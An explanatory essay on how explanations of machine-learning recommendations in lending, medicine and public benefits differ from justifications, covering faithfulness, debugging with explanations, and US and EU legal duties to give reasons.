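# Explaining a model's recommendation so that the human decision-maker can give reasons for it

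## What it means to give a reason for a model's recommendation

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use machine-learning models to score individual cases. Such a model is a formula or program whose numerical settings come from past cases. It takes in facts about a new case, called *features*, and returns a score, a category or a probability. A feature might be a debt ratio, a blood value or the number of claims in a year. The organisation turns the output into a *recommendation*, such as to refuse, admit or investigate, and passes it to the *decision-maker*, the person who makes the decision and answers for it. The *affected person* is the applicant, patient or claimant whom the decision concerns.

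Eventually someone, such as the affected person, a supervisor, an auditor or a judge, will ask the decision-maker to explain a decision, and in some fields the law requires an answer. Citing the model's score is a poor answer. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes Dutch childcare-benefit cases in which opaque risk scores contributed to discrimination against families, and the authorities could offer no explanation beyond the computer's output. They lacked a *rationale*, meaning reasons that a decision-maker can state for following or rejecting a recommendation in a particular case.

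### A loan scorecard

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on late payments, debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to paying debts) and time in their current job, and passes anyone who reaches 80 points. One applicant has two late payments, a ratio of 45% and two years in her current job.

| Feature | Rule | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 minus 15 for each | 2 | 20 |
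| Debt-to-income ratio | 80 minus the percentage | 45% | 35 |
| Years in current job | 5 for each | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 or more passes | | **65** |

She falls 15 points short, the scorecard recommends refusal, and the loan officer refuses.

The table is a complete *explanation*, an account of what led the model to its output. It does not provide a *justification*, an account of why the output or the decision is right by the standards of the field, the institution or the law. A reader can follow every step of the arithmetic and still wonder why a late payment lowers the score by 15 points and not 5, or why the pass mark is 80. This gap is easy to overlook when the scorecard is sensible, because most people can supply the justification themselves. For example, they can see that someone who already spends 45% of her income on debts has less left for a new instalment.

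### True of the model, and no reason at all

The gap has been easier to see in medicine. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* adds that the model had no features for this later treatment.

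Suppose that an emergency doctor receives a low risk score for an asthmatic patient, together with a recommendation to send her home, and asks why. "Her asthma lowered the score" is exactly right as an explanation, and it justifies nothing. Doctors know asthma as a risk factor for pneumonia, and sending her home on that ground would withdraw the treatment that made the number low in the first place. It is, however, a very good reason for rejecting the recommendation, and a doctor who keeps the patient in can say so to anyone who asks. (A developer would use the same fact to repair the model, which is a different job with different needs.)

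Now suppose the hospital adds a text generator trained on doctors' notes, and it prints "Low risk: young patient, normal oxygen level, no confusion." Any doctor would accept those as grounds for sending someone home. But if the score was low mainly because of the patient's asthma, the sentence misstates why the model gave that score, and the doctor no longer has the one piece of information that would have stopped her. Lipton saw this risk in systems that train one model to act and another to imitate human explanations, because the explanations may not describe the first model's decisions, "however plausible they appear".

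Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and *plausibility* to mean how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. The judge would arguably be better off with no explanation, since she would at least know that she lacked a reason.

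The judge also cannot tell by careful reading whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Good results do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misreport what drove the output.

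Faithfulness is also different from correctness about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu in which a faithful explanation describes the model's decision process, whereas good arguments for the right answer are independent of that process. For example, "Asthma lowered the score" is a faithful explanation even though it is medically wrong as a reason. The generator's sentence gives a medically plausible reason but is unfaithful.

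### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers of science have long drawn a similar distinction. Hans Reichenbach coined the English phrases "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry describes the first as the thinking that actually took place and the second as the defence of its correctness. Einstein's biography belongs to the context of discovery, and the arguments and evidence for relativity belong to the context of justification. How someone arrived at a theory doesn't settle whether it is correct, since a theory that came in a dream can be well supported and a careful procedure can produce a false one.

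How to draw the line has been disputed ever since. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene proposes keeping only the distinction between describing how someone came to accept a claim and evaluating whether the claim is justified. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) shows that even this does not fit Reichenbach's 1938 text well. Reichenbach largely contrasted the psychology of discovery with another kind of description, a "rational reconstruction", which is an orderly version of the scientist's argument that leaves out stray thoughts. Such a reconstruction may contain logical errors, and criticising them is a separate task. An explanation of a model's recommendation can reasonably work the same way. It may leave out nearly all of the computation, but if it also leaves out the mistake about asthma, it no longer describes that model.

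Górski applies the old distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification to credit scoring. He argues that technical explanation methods describe the context of discovery, whereas a refused borrower needs the context of justification: the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. We don't expect a judge to report which neurons fired as she decided a case. A court that relies on an expert also cannot justify its judgment just by saying that the expert decided, and Górski expects the same of a bank that buys a credit score from an outside provider.

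The analogy is good, but even if justification is a separate exercise, the officer should not ignore what the model computed and simply assemble the best available case for refusal. Lipton points out that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and that an explanation method tuned to satisfy its audience could do the same at scale. If the score influenced the decision, a respectable reason unrelated to the score conceals part of the basis for it. But an officer who has independent grounds for refusing can state those grounds as her own.

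### From the model's weights to the evidence

Computer scientists met the same problem in practice. Older expert systems followed explicit rules, so a user who saw which rules the system had applied could judge the conclusion herself. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) argues that with learned models, explaining how a prediction came about no longer automatically justifies it. An expert in the subject who is not an expert in machine learning may learn nothing from seeing the model's weights. The paper proposes a short narrative about the evidence behind the prediction rather than about the model.

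They build it for linear classifiers, models that multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. A feature's effect in a case is its weight times its value. Its importance is the effect one would expect, which they calculate from the feature's average value among training cases of the predicted class. Comparing the two assigns the feature a role:

- A large positive effect where one expected it is normal evidence for the prediction.
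- A large positive effect where one expected little is exceptional evidence.
- A weak effect from a feature that usually contributes a lot is missing evidence.
- A feature that pulled the other way is counter-evidence.

Missing evidence is the most interesting of these because people notice when an expected sign is absent, and earlier work on explanation often ignored it.

To test the method, 33 crowd workers answered 1,948 questions about whether to buy anonymous stocks, given the forecasts of a model that was right 58.5% of the time. Workers who saw only the forecast chose correctly in 23.9% of cases, compared with 32.2% for those who also saw a chart and a written justification. The latter group agreed with the model slightly less often (81.3% against 85.2%), which Biran and McKeown take as a sign that the justification helped people see when the forecast was wrong. The gains were modest,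 the workers had no special experience of investment, and every group chose correctly less than half the time, partly because workers rarely chose to buy. Nobody asked the workers to state a reason. A more important limit here is that the method shows which evidence counted and how unusual that was, but leaves the reader to judge whether it should have counted. Applied to the pneumonia model, it would list asthma as evidence for low risk.

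### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

Faithfulness depends a good deal on where the explanation comes from. Lipton's paper distinguished transparent models from post-hoc explanations, a division the field still uses. In the strictest sense, a model is *transparent* if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, as anyone can with the loan scorecard. In a weaker sense, each input and weight need only have a meaning that can be put into words. A third sense concerns how well the training procedure is understood. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that its own calculation can serve as the explanation. An opaque model needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output: a text, a picture, a simpler model that imitates the original near one case, or a set of similar past cases.

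Post-hoc methods let an organisation keep an accurate but opaque model, but their explanations may not be faithful to how the model reached its recommendation. Lipton notes that humans offer only this kind of explanation for their own decisions, since we may decide by one process and explain by another. A simple-looking model does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. No one can grasp a linear model with thousands of features, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model is possible, since an approximation must lose something, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of case.

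### What a usable rationale needs

These distinctions imply that a usable rationale must be true of the model, specific to the case, stated in the field's own terms, relevant by the field's standards, and open to checking.

A reason must be true to the model, so the officer can't give "your income is too low" as a reason for refusing the loan applicant, even though it sounds believable. Income affects the score only through the debt ratio, and a much richer applicant with proportionally larger debts would get the same 35 points. When the officer overrides the model, whatever she says about the score must still be true to the model, as in the example of the doctor and the asthma.

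The statement "We consider payment history, existing debt and job stability" accurately describes the scorecard, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant because it is equally true of everyone who was accepted. Averages can also mislead. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight on average, but credit history decided one particular case.

The people who have to use a reason want it in their own field's terms. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes a model that advises a physician against antibiotics. One account of the advice lists the model's coefficients for sore throat, fever, cough and other factors, and ends with a 5–10% probability that the illness is bacterial. The other tells the physician that antibiotics would almost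 certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance. Only the second resembles what a physician would tell a patient. (Broniatowski calls it an "interpretation" and reserves "explanation" for the first, but usage varies a lot in this literature.) Plain words can also lose precision. Broniatowski renders 5–10% as "virtually nil", which understates a chance of up to one in ten, and a doctor with a frail patient might well want the number.

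The asthma explanation failed on relevance. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates two questions that justification can involve: whether the model's output is reliable, and whether the decision is fair and rests on legitimate considerations. A feature can satisfy one without the other. For example, an applicant's neighbourhood might predict default quite well and still be a ground that no lender should use. Individual decision-makers mostly can't establish reliability themselves. The loan officer can explain why debt matters to repayment, but she depends on the lender's validation for the 15 points and the pass mark of 80, and an honest rationale would include that fact.

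Finally, someone must be able to find out if the reason is wrong. Lipton suggests that an explanation a person can contest needs clear reasoning from claims that could prove false, and a way to change the decision if they do. The applicant's two late payments, 45% ratio and two years in the job are claims of this kind, because she can check each against her own records. If one of the late payments was the bank's mistake, the first line of the table rises from 20 to 35, her total becomes exactly 80, and she passes.

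## How this differs from finding a model's errors

If the bank recorded a late payment by mistake, the loan officer can correct the applicant's file and approve the loan without changing the scorecard. But if the bank's software logs a late payment whenever a customer switches accounts, many other applicants have also lost 15 points, and each of their files looks ordinary. Someone has to compare hundreds of cases to find the fault, and then repair it. Engineers use explanations for this work, often the same kinds an officer might receive.

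Researchers don't always make clear whether their method should help a decision-maker give reasons or help find a model's errors. Molnar admits in *Goals of Interpretability* that people who propose new methods rarely discuss their goals, and that his own book had no chapter on goals until its third edition.

| | Finding a model's errors | Giving a reason for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader** | Engineer, data scientist or auditor | Decision-maker, then the affected person |
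| **Cases** | Many, especially odd ones | One |
| **Vocabulary** | Anything the engineer can trace, including raw variable names | The terms of the field |
| **Time** | Hours or days | Minutes, often with someone waiting |
| **Success** | The engineer finds a real defect | The decision-maker states a correct reason |

An engineer looking for a model's errors is interested in whatever looks strange. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) quotes a consultant who finds that the most important features are usually banal, and that novel ones tend to start around the fifth or sixth. A loan officer should instead give the main reason for a refusal, such as the applicant's debt, even if it is banal.

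Engineers and decision-makers use different terms, which causes trouble when engineers hand their work over. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a clear rationale. The decision-makers then ask why one variable matters more than another, what would happen if they changed something, and whether they can trust the data. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues about doctors who had five things they always look at. A ranking of 200 features was useless to these doctors, and a top ten was not much better if they couldn't act on the items in it.

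Engineers can also wait longer for results. In the same interviews, a data engineer at a bank said that results from a rerun over historical data could take several days, which is too slow for an officer who is meeting with an applicant.

The most important difference is the standard of success. An explanation that is sometimes wrong may still be useful to an engineer looking for errors, because she can discard nine leads out of ten and still find one. But an officer who gives an applicant a false reason has misinformed that applicant, even if she gave nine others correct ones.

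### Who has used explanations, and for what

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who had no explanation tools and described what they wanted from them. The other 30 or so described what their organisations had tried. Engineers and data scientists were the main readers of explanations, which they used to check models before launch. Of the study's eight deployed uses, five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

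The organisations did not show explanations more widely because the explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a correlation with no causal basis. Some explanations also took too long to compute, and some could leak private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and when engineers ran it anyway, the results were always the same very unusual drivers, who influenced everybody's premium. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this could help someone looking for outliers but does not help an ordinary driver understand her own premium.

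Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found more interest in the decision-maker's problem. They distinguish model builders, model consumers and "model breakers", meaning the domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for faults in a model. Participants wanted explanations to help them improve models and win colleagues' trust, but also to support decisions. Bank staff had to justify loan refusals to customers. Sales representatives were often even keener than the customers to know the reasons, because they hoped to turn the refusal into an approval. However, 17 of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the evidence about doctors and bank staff comes mostly from people who built models for them.

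Both studies describe practice up to about 2020. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen had wanted explanations for debugging, 20 for enhancing trust and 20 for understanding patterns in data (they could choose more than one), while only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Fifteen had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Language-processing practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also raised the second problem. The survey is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer it. It can't show how much practice has changed since 2020, but it gives no sign that the decision-maker's problem has gone away.

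### How an engineer debugs with explanations

The best-known demonstration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a method that imitates a complex model near one case with a much simpler one. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if the picture contained snow, or just a light patch at the bottom.

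The researchers then showed 10 of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. At this point, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction. After that, only three still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

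An engineer with a real model would similarly collect predictions, including mistakes, look at what drove them, guess at a rule, and test the guess on new pictures, such as a wolf on grass. Then she would change the training data. The explanations matter here because accuracy can be misleading. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right 94.0% of the time on posts from the collection it had learned from, but only 57.3% of the time on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on features such as message headers and authors' names. Crowd workers with no knowledge of machine learning looked at explanations and marked words to delete. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of work in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

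These are good results for debugging, but the task in the husky experiment was fairly easy. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, and the two mistakes gave them a strong hint.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault to test *feature attribution* methods, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered. In one test they put every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting model could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when no animals were present, and the attributions correctly highlighted the background. Mislabelled training pictures were harder to detect, because the highlights for such a picture looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one. Their similarity scores were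 between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

In the same study, 54 people took the role of quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed recognition model. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Most could see that the model with the background fault relied on the wrong part of the picture, yet they did not firmly reject it. The median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the method. They gave much lower ratings to a model trained on mislabelled data, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

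A fault that nobody suspects is harder still to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who doesn't know that her model for detecting knee arthritis on X-rays relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. To study this situation, they trained models on images with an added tag, striped pattern or blurred background. Explanations of the models' predictions for images without these additions gave no conclusive sign of a fault. The attributions also raised false alarms and could highlight a tag that the model did not use.

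In a test of the methods on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, no method helped participants who had not been warned of a possible fault. Only one helped those who had been warned, and only with faults they could see in the picture. That method tests whether a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), participants also struggled to find planted faults in fairly simple examples, though many were inexperienced and the tools were not dedicated debuggers. The paper's discussion suggests that experienced users may mostly use such tools to confirm what they already suspect.

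So the explanations are most useful to an engineer who already has a suspicion and can choose cases to test it. A caseworker normally has no such suspicion and sees whichever case comes next. If the hospital's tag isn't on that X-ray, nothing in the explanation will make her think of it.

### Looking inside the network

Some researchers study what happens inside a neural network rather than its inputs. The network turns its inputs into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents those numbers using a large set of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name each concept by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

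In principle, this lets an auditor look for things that are not in the list of features. If a benefits model reads caseworkers' notes, for example, she might find an internal signal that responds to signs of foreign nationality, and then check whether it affects the scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 617 papers on explanation from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 31% concerned concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders. But they also note that "concept" has no settled definition, and that it is unclear how the designer's choices, such as how few concepts may be active at once, affect what the results mean. Studies they cite found sparse autoencoders inadequate for steering a model's behaviour and worse at it than simpler methods.

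An auditor can tolerate some of this uncertainty, since she can treat a named concept as a lead and test it over thousands of cases. A caseworker can't do that. A claimant can dispute that he missed an appointment, but he can't dispute that concept 4,112 was active when the network processed his file. Even a correct label would only help to explain the score, not to justify it. The method also doesn't work on models that aren't neural networks, and many of the organisations Bhatt and colleagues spoke to still used older types, such as logistic regression.

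### What helps the officer can hide the fault

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a larger model that has three features about late payments. This table shows how many points each feature added or took away for two applicants, compared with an average applicant.

| Feature | Applicant A | Points | Applicant B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
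| Late payments in the past five years | 2 | −10 | 1 | −5 |
| Months since the latest one | 1 | +15 | 58 | −15 |
| **Payment history** | | **−20** | | **−20** |

A loan officer doesn't want three lines about the same thing, so the lender shows her only the last row, "Payment history". The sum is right, but grouping the features hides an error in the rows above. Applicant A gained 15 points for having paid late last month, whereas applicant B lost 15 because his only late payment was nearly five years ago. An engineer who saw those rows would soon suspect the cause, which is that the database stores 0 months for people who have never paid late, so the model has learned to associate low numbers with good borrowers. Applicant B gets a reason that sounds fair, and he can't tell that most of it comes from a coding mistake.

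Smoothing a model's behavior can also hide problems. The head of machine learning at an internet company told Hong and colleagues that her team forces models to obey rules people expect, such as that a higher grade average never counts against anyone. Users found such models easier to trust. She added that if a rule greatly reduces a model's accuracy, one has to ask why. An engineer who imposes the rule without first looking at the unconstrained model won't see the drop in accuracy that should prompt this question.

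At some organisations in the study by Bhatt and colleagues, human experts evaluated explanations before users saw them, and many organisations thought it was key that explanations stay close to expert intuition. This is understandable if customers will read the explanations. But if reviewers remove whatever looks odd, they remove the engineer's best evidence of the model's errors, such as the pneumonia model's use of asthma.

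### When a bad reason exposes an error

An explanation serves both purposes when a professional sees a reason in it that makes no sense. Molnar gives the example of officials who receive a forecast of unusually low water supply. Before they start drought measures, they may want to check why the model predicts a shortage. If the explanation conflicts with what they know about the area, they can question the forecast and investigate. The conflict gives them a reason for not following the forecast and gives the engineers a possible error to look into. A participant in Hong and colleagues' study said that talking to domain experts sometimes revealed features her team had not coded properly.

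A conflict with expert opinion doesn't prove the model is wrong. The consultant who looked at the fifth and sixth features also spoke of his clients' "superstitions", beliefs about their business that were mostly true but occasionally just folk wisdom. The examples here are anecdotes, so we can't infer from them how often people catch a wrong recommendation.

Someone also has to act on what the professional notices. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a domain expert may want to impose a safety rule on a model but have no authority to retrain it. In their study, 13 of the 34 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that organisations must give people enough time to consider explanations, and should have routines for discussing them so that the organisation learns. Without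 these, an officer who notices the strange 15 points may just override the model for applicant B, and the next applicant will have the same problem.

### Can one explanation serve both?

For a very small model, the same explanation can nearly serve both to give reasons for a decision and to find the model's errors. The original loan scorecard has only three rows, so a loan officer and an engineer can read the same table. Even then, the engineer has to compare many such tables before she can see that the bank's software is recording late payments that never happened.

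One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study tried to use a single set of numbers both to check a larger model and to explain its decisions. It helped lenders explain credit decisions with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the values to check that the model used the features a human would use. Later, support staff could use the same values to tell customers what had gone into a decision. The study's example of such a message is "55% of the decision was decided by your age". This is a useful warning for a risk analyst, who will want to know why age dominates and whether the lender may use it. But it is a very poor reason to give a customer, because it doesn't explain why her age should matter and she can't change it. The company also generated the values only after the lender's staff had decided whether to override the model,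 so the values could not have been the staff's reason for their decision.

An alternative is to give each audience its own explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes keeping technical explanations for validation and using a language model to translate them for professionals. The technical explanation answers "How did the algorithm decide?" and the translation answers "Why does this make sense?" Users in the accompanying healthcare study did want help with practical reasoning and documentation. But asking the second question presupposes that the recommendation makes sense, and a doctor needs to be able to conclude that it doesn't.

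The officer and the engineer therefore mostly need to see different things on the screen, but both versions should come from the same underlying explanation. The officer can see a single line for payment history, as long as she can open it to see the three rows it adds up, and the engineer can use those same rows across thousands of applicants. If the lender produced the two versions separately, the officer's version could still sound reasonable long after the model had gone wrong.

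## What the law requires the reason to contain

The lender in the last example could show its officer one line about payment history instead of three. It has less choice about what to tell a refused applicant, because credit laws in the United States and the European Union entitle her to reasons. Other laws cover medical software and decisions by public agencies, and some of these entitle the professional or her employer to an explanation, rather than the person the decision affects.

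| Law | Who owes the reason, and to whom | What it must contain | What the model or the system around it must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | Lender to refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | The scored factors that counted most against this applicant |
| FDA guidance (US medical software) | Software maker to doctor | The basis of the recommendation | The patient data used and the evidence behind the recommendation |
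| GDPR (EU personal data) | Organisation that decides automatically, to the person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic and its consequences | How this person's data led to this result |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Lender to borrower | A clear explanation of the credit assessment | How the score came about and how it affected the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (EU) | Developer to the organisation using the system | What staff need to interpret and oversee the output | Output that staff can interpret and override |
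| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organisation using the system, to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A record of the recommendation and of what staff did with it |

### Principal reasons in American credit law

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. If it refuses, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. It can't just say that she missed the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, so "You scored 65 and needed 80" is not enough.

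The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this field, explains the rule in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what that factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that she hadn't lived at her address for long enough.

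Regulation B therefore requires an explanation but no justification. A lender can tell an applicant that it denied her loan because of her car without telling her why the car should matter.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the principal reasons by either of two methods. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose that people who only just passed our lender's scorecard averaged 38 points for late payments. The applicant with two late payments got 20, so the lender would rank this gap of 18 points against her gaps for debt and time in the job.

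The *reference group* is the people whose averages the lender uses for comparison. The choice of group matters because comparing an applicant with people who just passed can produce different reasons for the same refusal than comparing her with all applicants. The comparison with people who just passed seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, which is where she fell short. The average of all applicants depends partly on who happens to apply.

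A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. Complex models have no table of points to subtract, so lenders that use them have to rely on this option and calculate each factor's contribution in some other way. Without a scorecard for comparison, it isn't obvious how they would show that the results are similar enough.

### When a person and a score decide together

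The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with an officer's judgment. The reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed:

- If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the model scored.
- If she passes on the score but the officer refuses after reading her file, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed, even if the model scored the same ones.
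- If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both.

Even in the last case, giving more than four reasons in total is unlikely to help the applicant. Some lenders refuse applications automatically on a single ground, such as bankruptcy, and must then name that ground.

An officer who refuses a loan because of the model's score can't replace the scored factors with a more presentable reason she thought of afterwards. To write an accurate letter, the lender needs to know both what the model calculated and which step decided the case.

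A lender that uses a credit bureau's score must still give its own reasons for refusing an applicant. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the main factors that lowered the score, but those factors explain only the score. If the lender refused because the applicant's credit report showed overdue debts, it has to name the overdue debts.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

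Under the CFPB's Circular 2022-03, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Under the bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which also covered lenders with complex models, a lender could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample refusal letters if those reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why it had refused.

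The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The acting director gave three grounds in the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was also cutting back enforcement and so had less need for guidance. Finally, he did not think that anyone's reliance on non-binding documents was a reason to keep them. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

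Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty never came from the circulars. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Regulation B changed in 2026, but the changes listed in Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026), a law firm's summary, concern indirect discrimination, special-purpose lending programmes and deadlines for small-business lending, not the reasons in a refusal letter.

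In practice, though, a lender with an opaque model may worry less about the CFPB than it did in 2023. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general also enforce consumer financial laws, some of which let individuals sue. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

### A doctor who can check the basis

American rules on medical software concern the information the doctor receives. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on clinical decision support software, which helps professionals make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. This software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

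This condition requires more than Regulation B in one respect. A lender may name "age of automobile" without explaining it, but a doctor who reads only "asthma" can't review the basis for a low predicted risk of death from pneumonia. She would also need to know that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and that it did so because asthmatic patients received extra treatment.

The condition still allows software that a doctor can't review in this way, but the software's maker loses the exemption and has to comply with the rules for medical devices. The condition helps the doctor form her own reasons but doesn't give the patient a right to an explanation. What the doctor owes the patient depends on other law.

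### European rights to an explanation

If an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

The rule on "purely" automated decisions can apply even when an officer makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it, as Górski explains. An officer who nearly always follows the score therefore doesn't take the case outside the GDPR just by adding her signature.

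In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form that let her understand which of her data were used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

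Our loan officer could meet much of this standard by telling the applicant, for example, "With one fewer late payment, you would have reached the 80 points you needed." This is true of the scorecard, specific to the applicant, and understandable without mathematics. The scorecard itself would give the applicant more arithmetic than she needs without showing what made the difference. Its three rows are still easy to read, though, and the Court's objection applies much more strongly to a model with hundreds of inputs.

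From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive will require a lender to give the borrower, on request, a clear and comprehensible explanation of how it assessed her creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower may also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment. Górski points out that the directive's threshold is lower than the GDPR's, since automated processing need only be "involved" in the assessment. A loan officer who weighs the score against other evidence and decides for herself still has to explain what the score contributed.

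The AI Act classifies some uses of AI as "high-risk", including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, which includes understanding its limits and being able to disregard or override its output. Both articles help the caseworker before she decides, but neither directly gives the claimant anything.

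Article 86 gives the claimant a right to an explanation when a decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A feature attribution doesn't show what role the system played. For a benefits claim, the agency would have to say, for example, that a high risk score led it to open an investigation, and that a caseworker then stopped the payments because two declarations of income didn't match. The agency can give this explanation only if someone recorded those steps.

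Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. Article 86 is therefore likely to matter most in fields such as public benefits, where no such rule exists.

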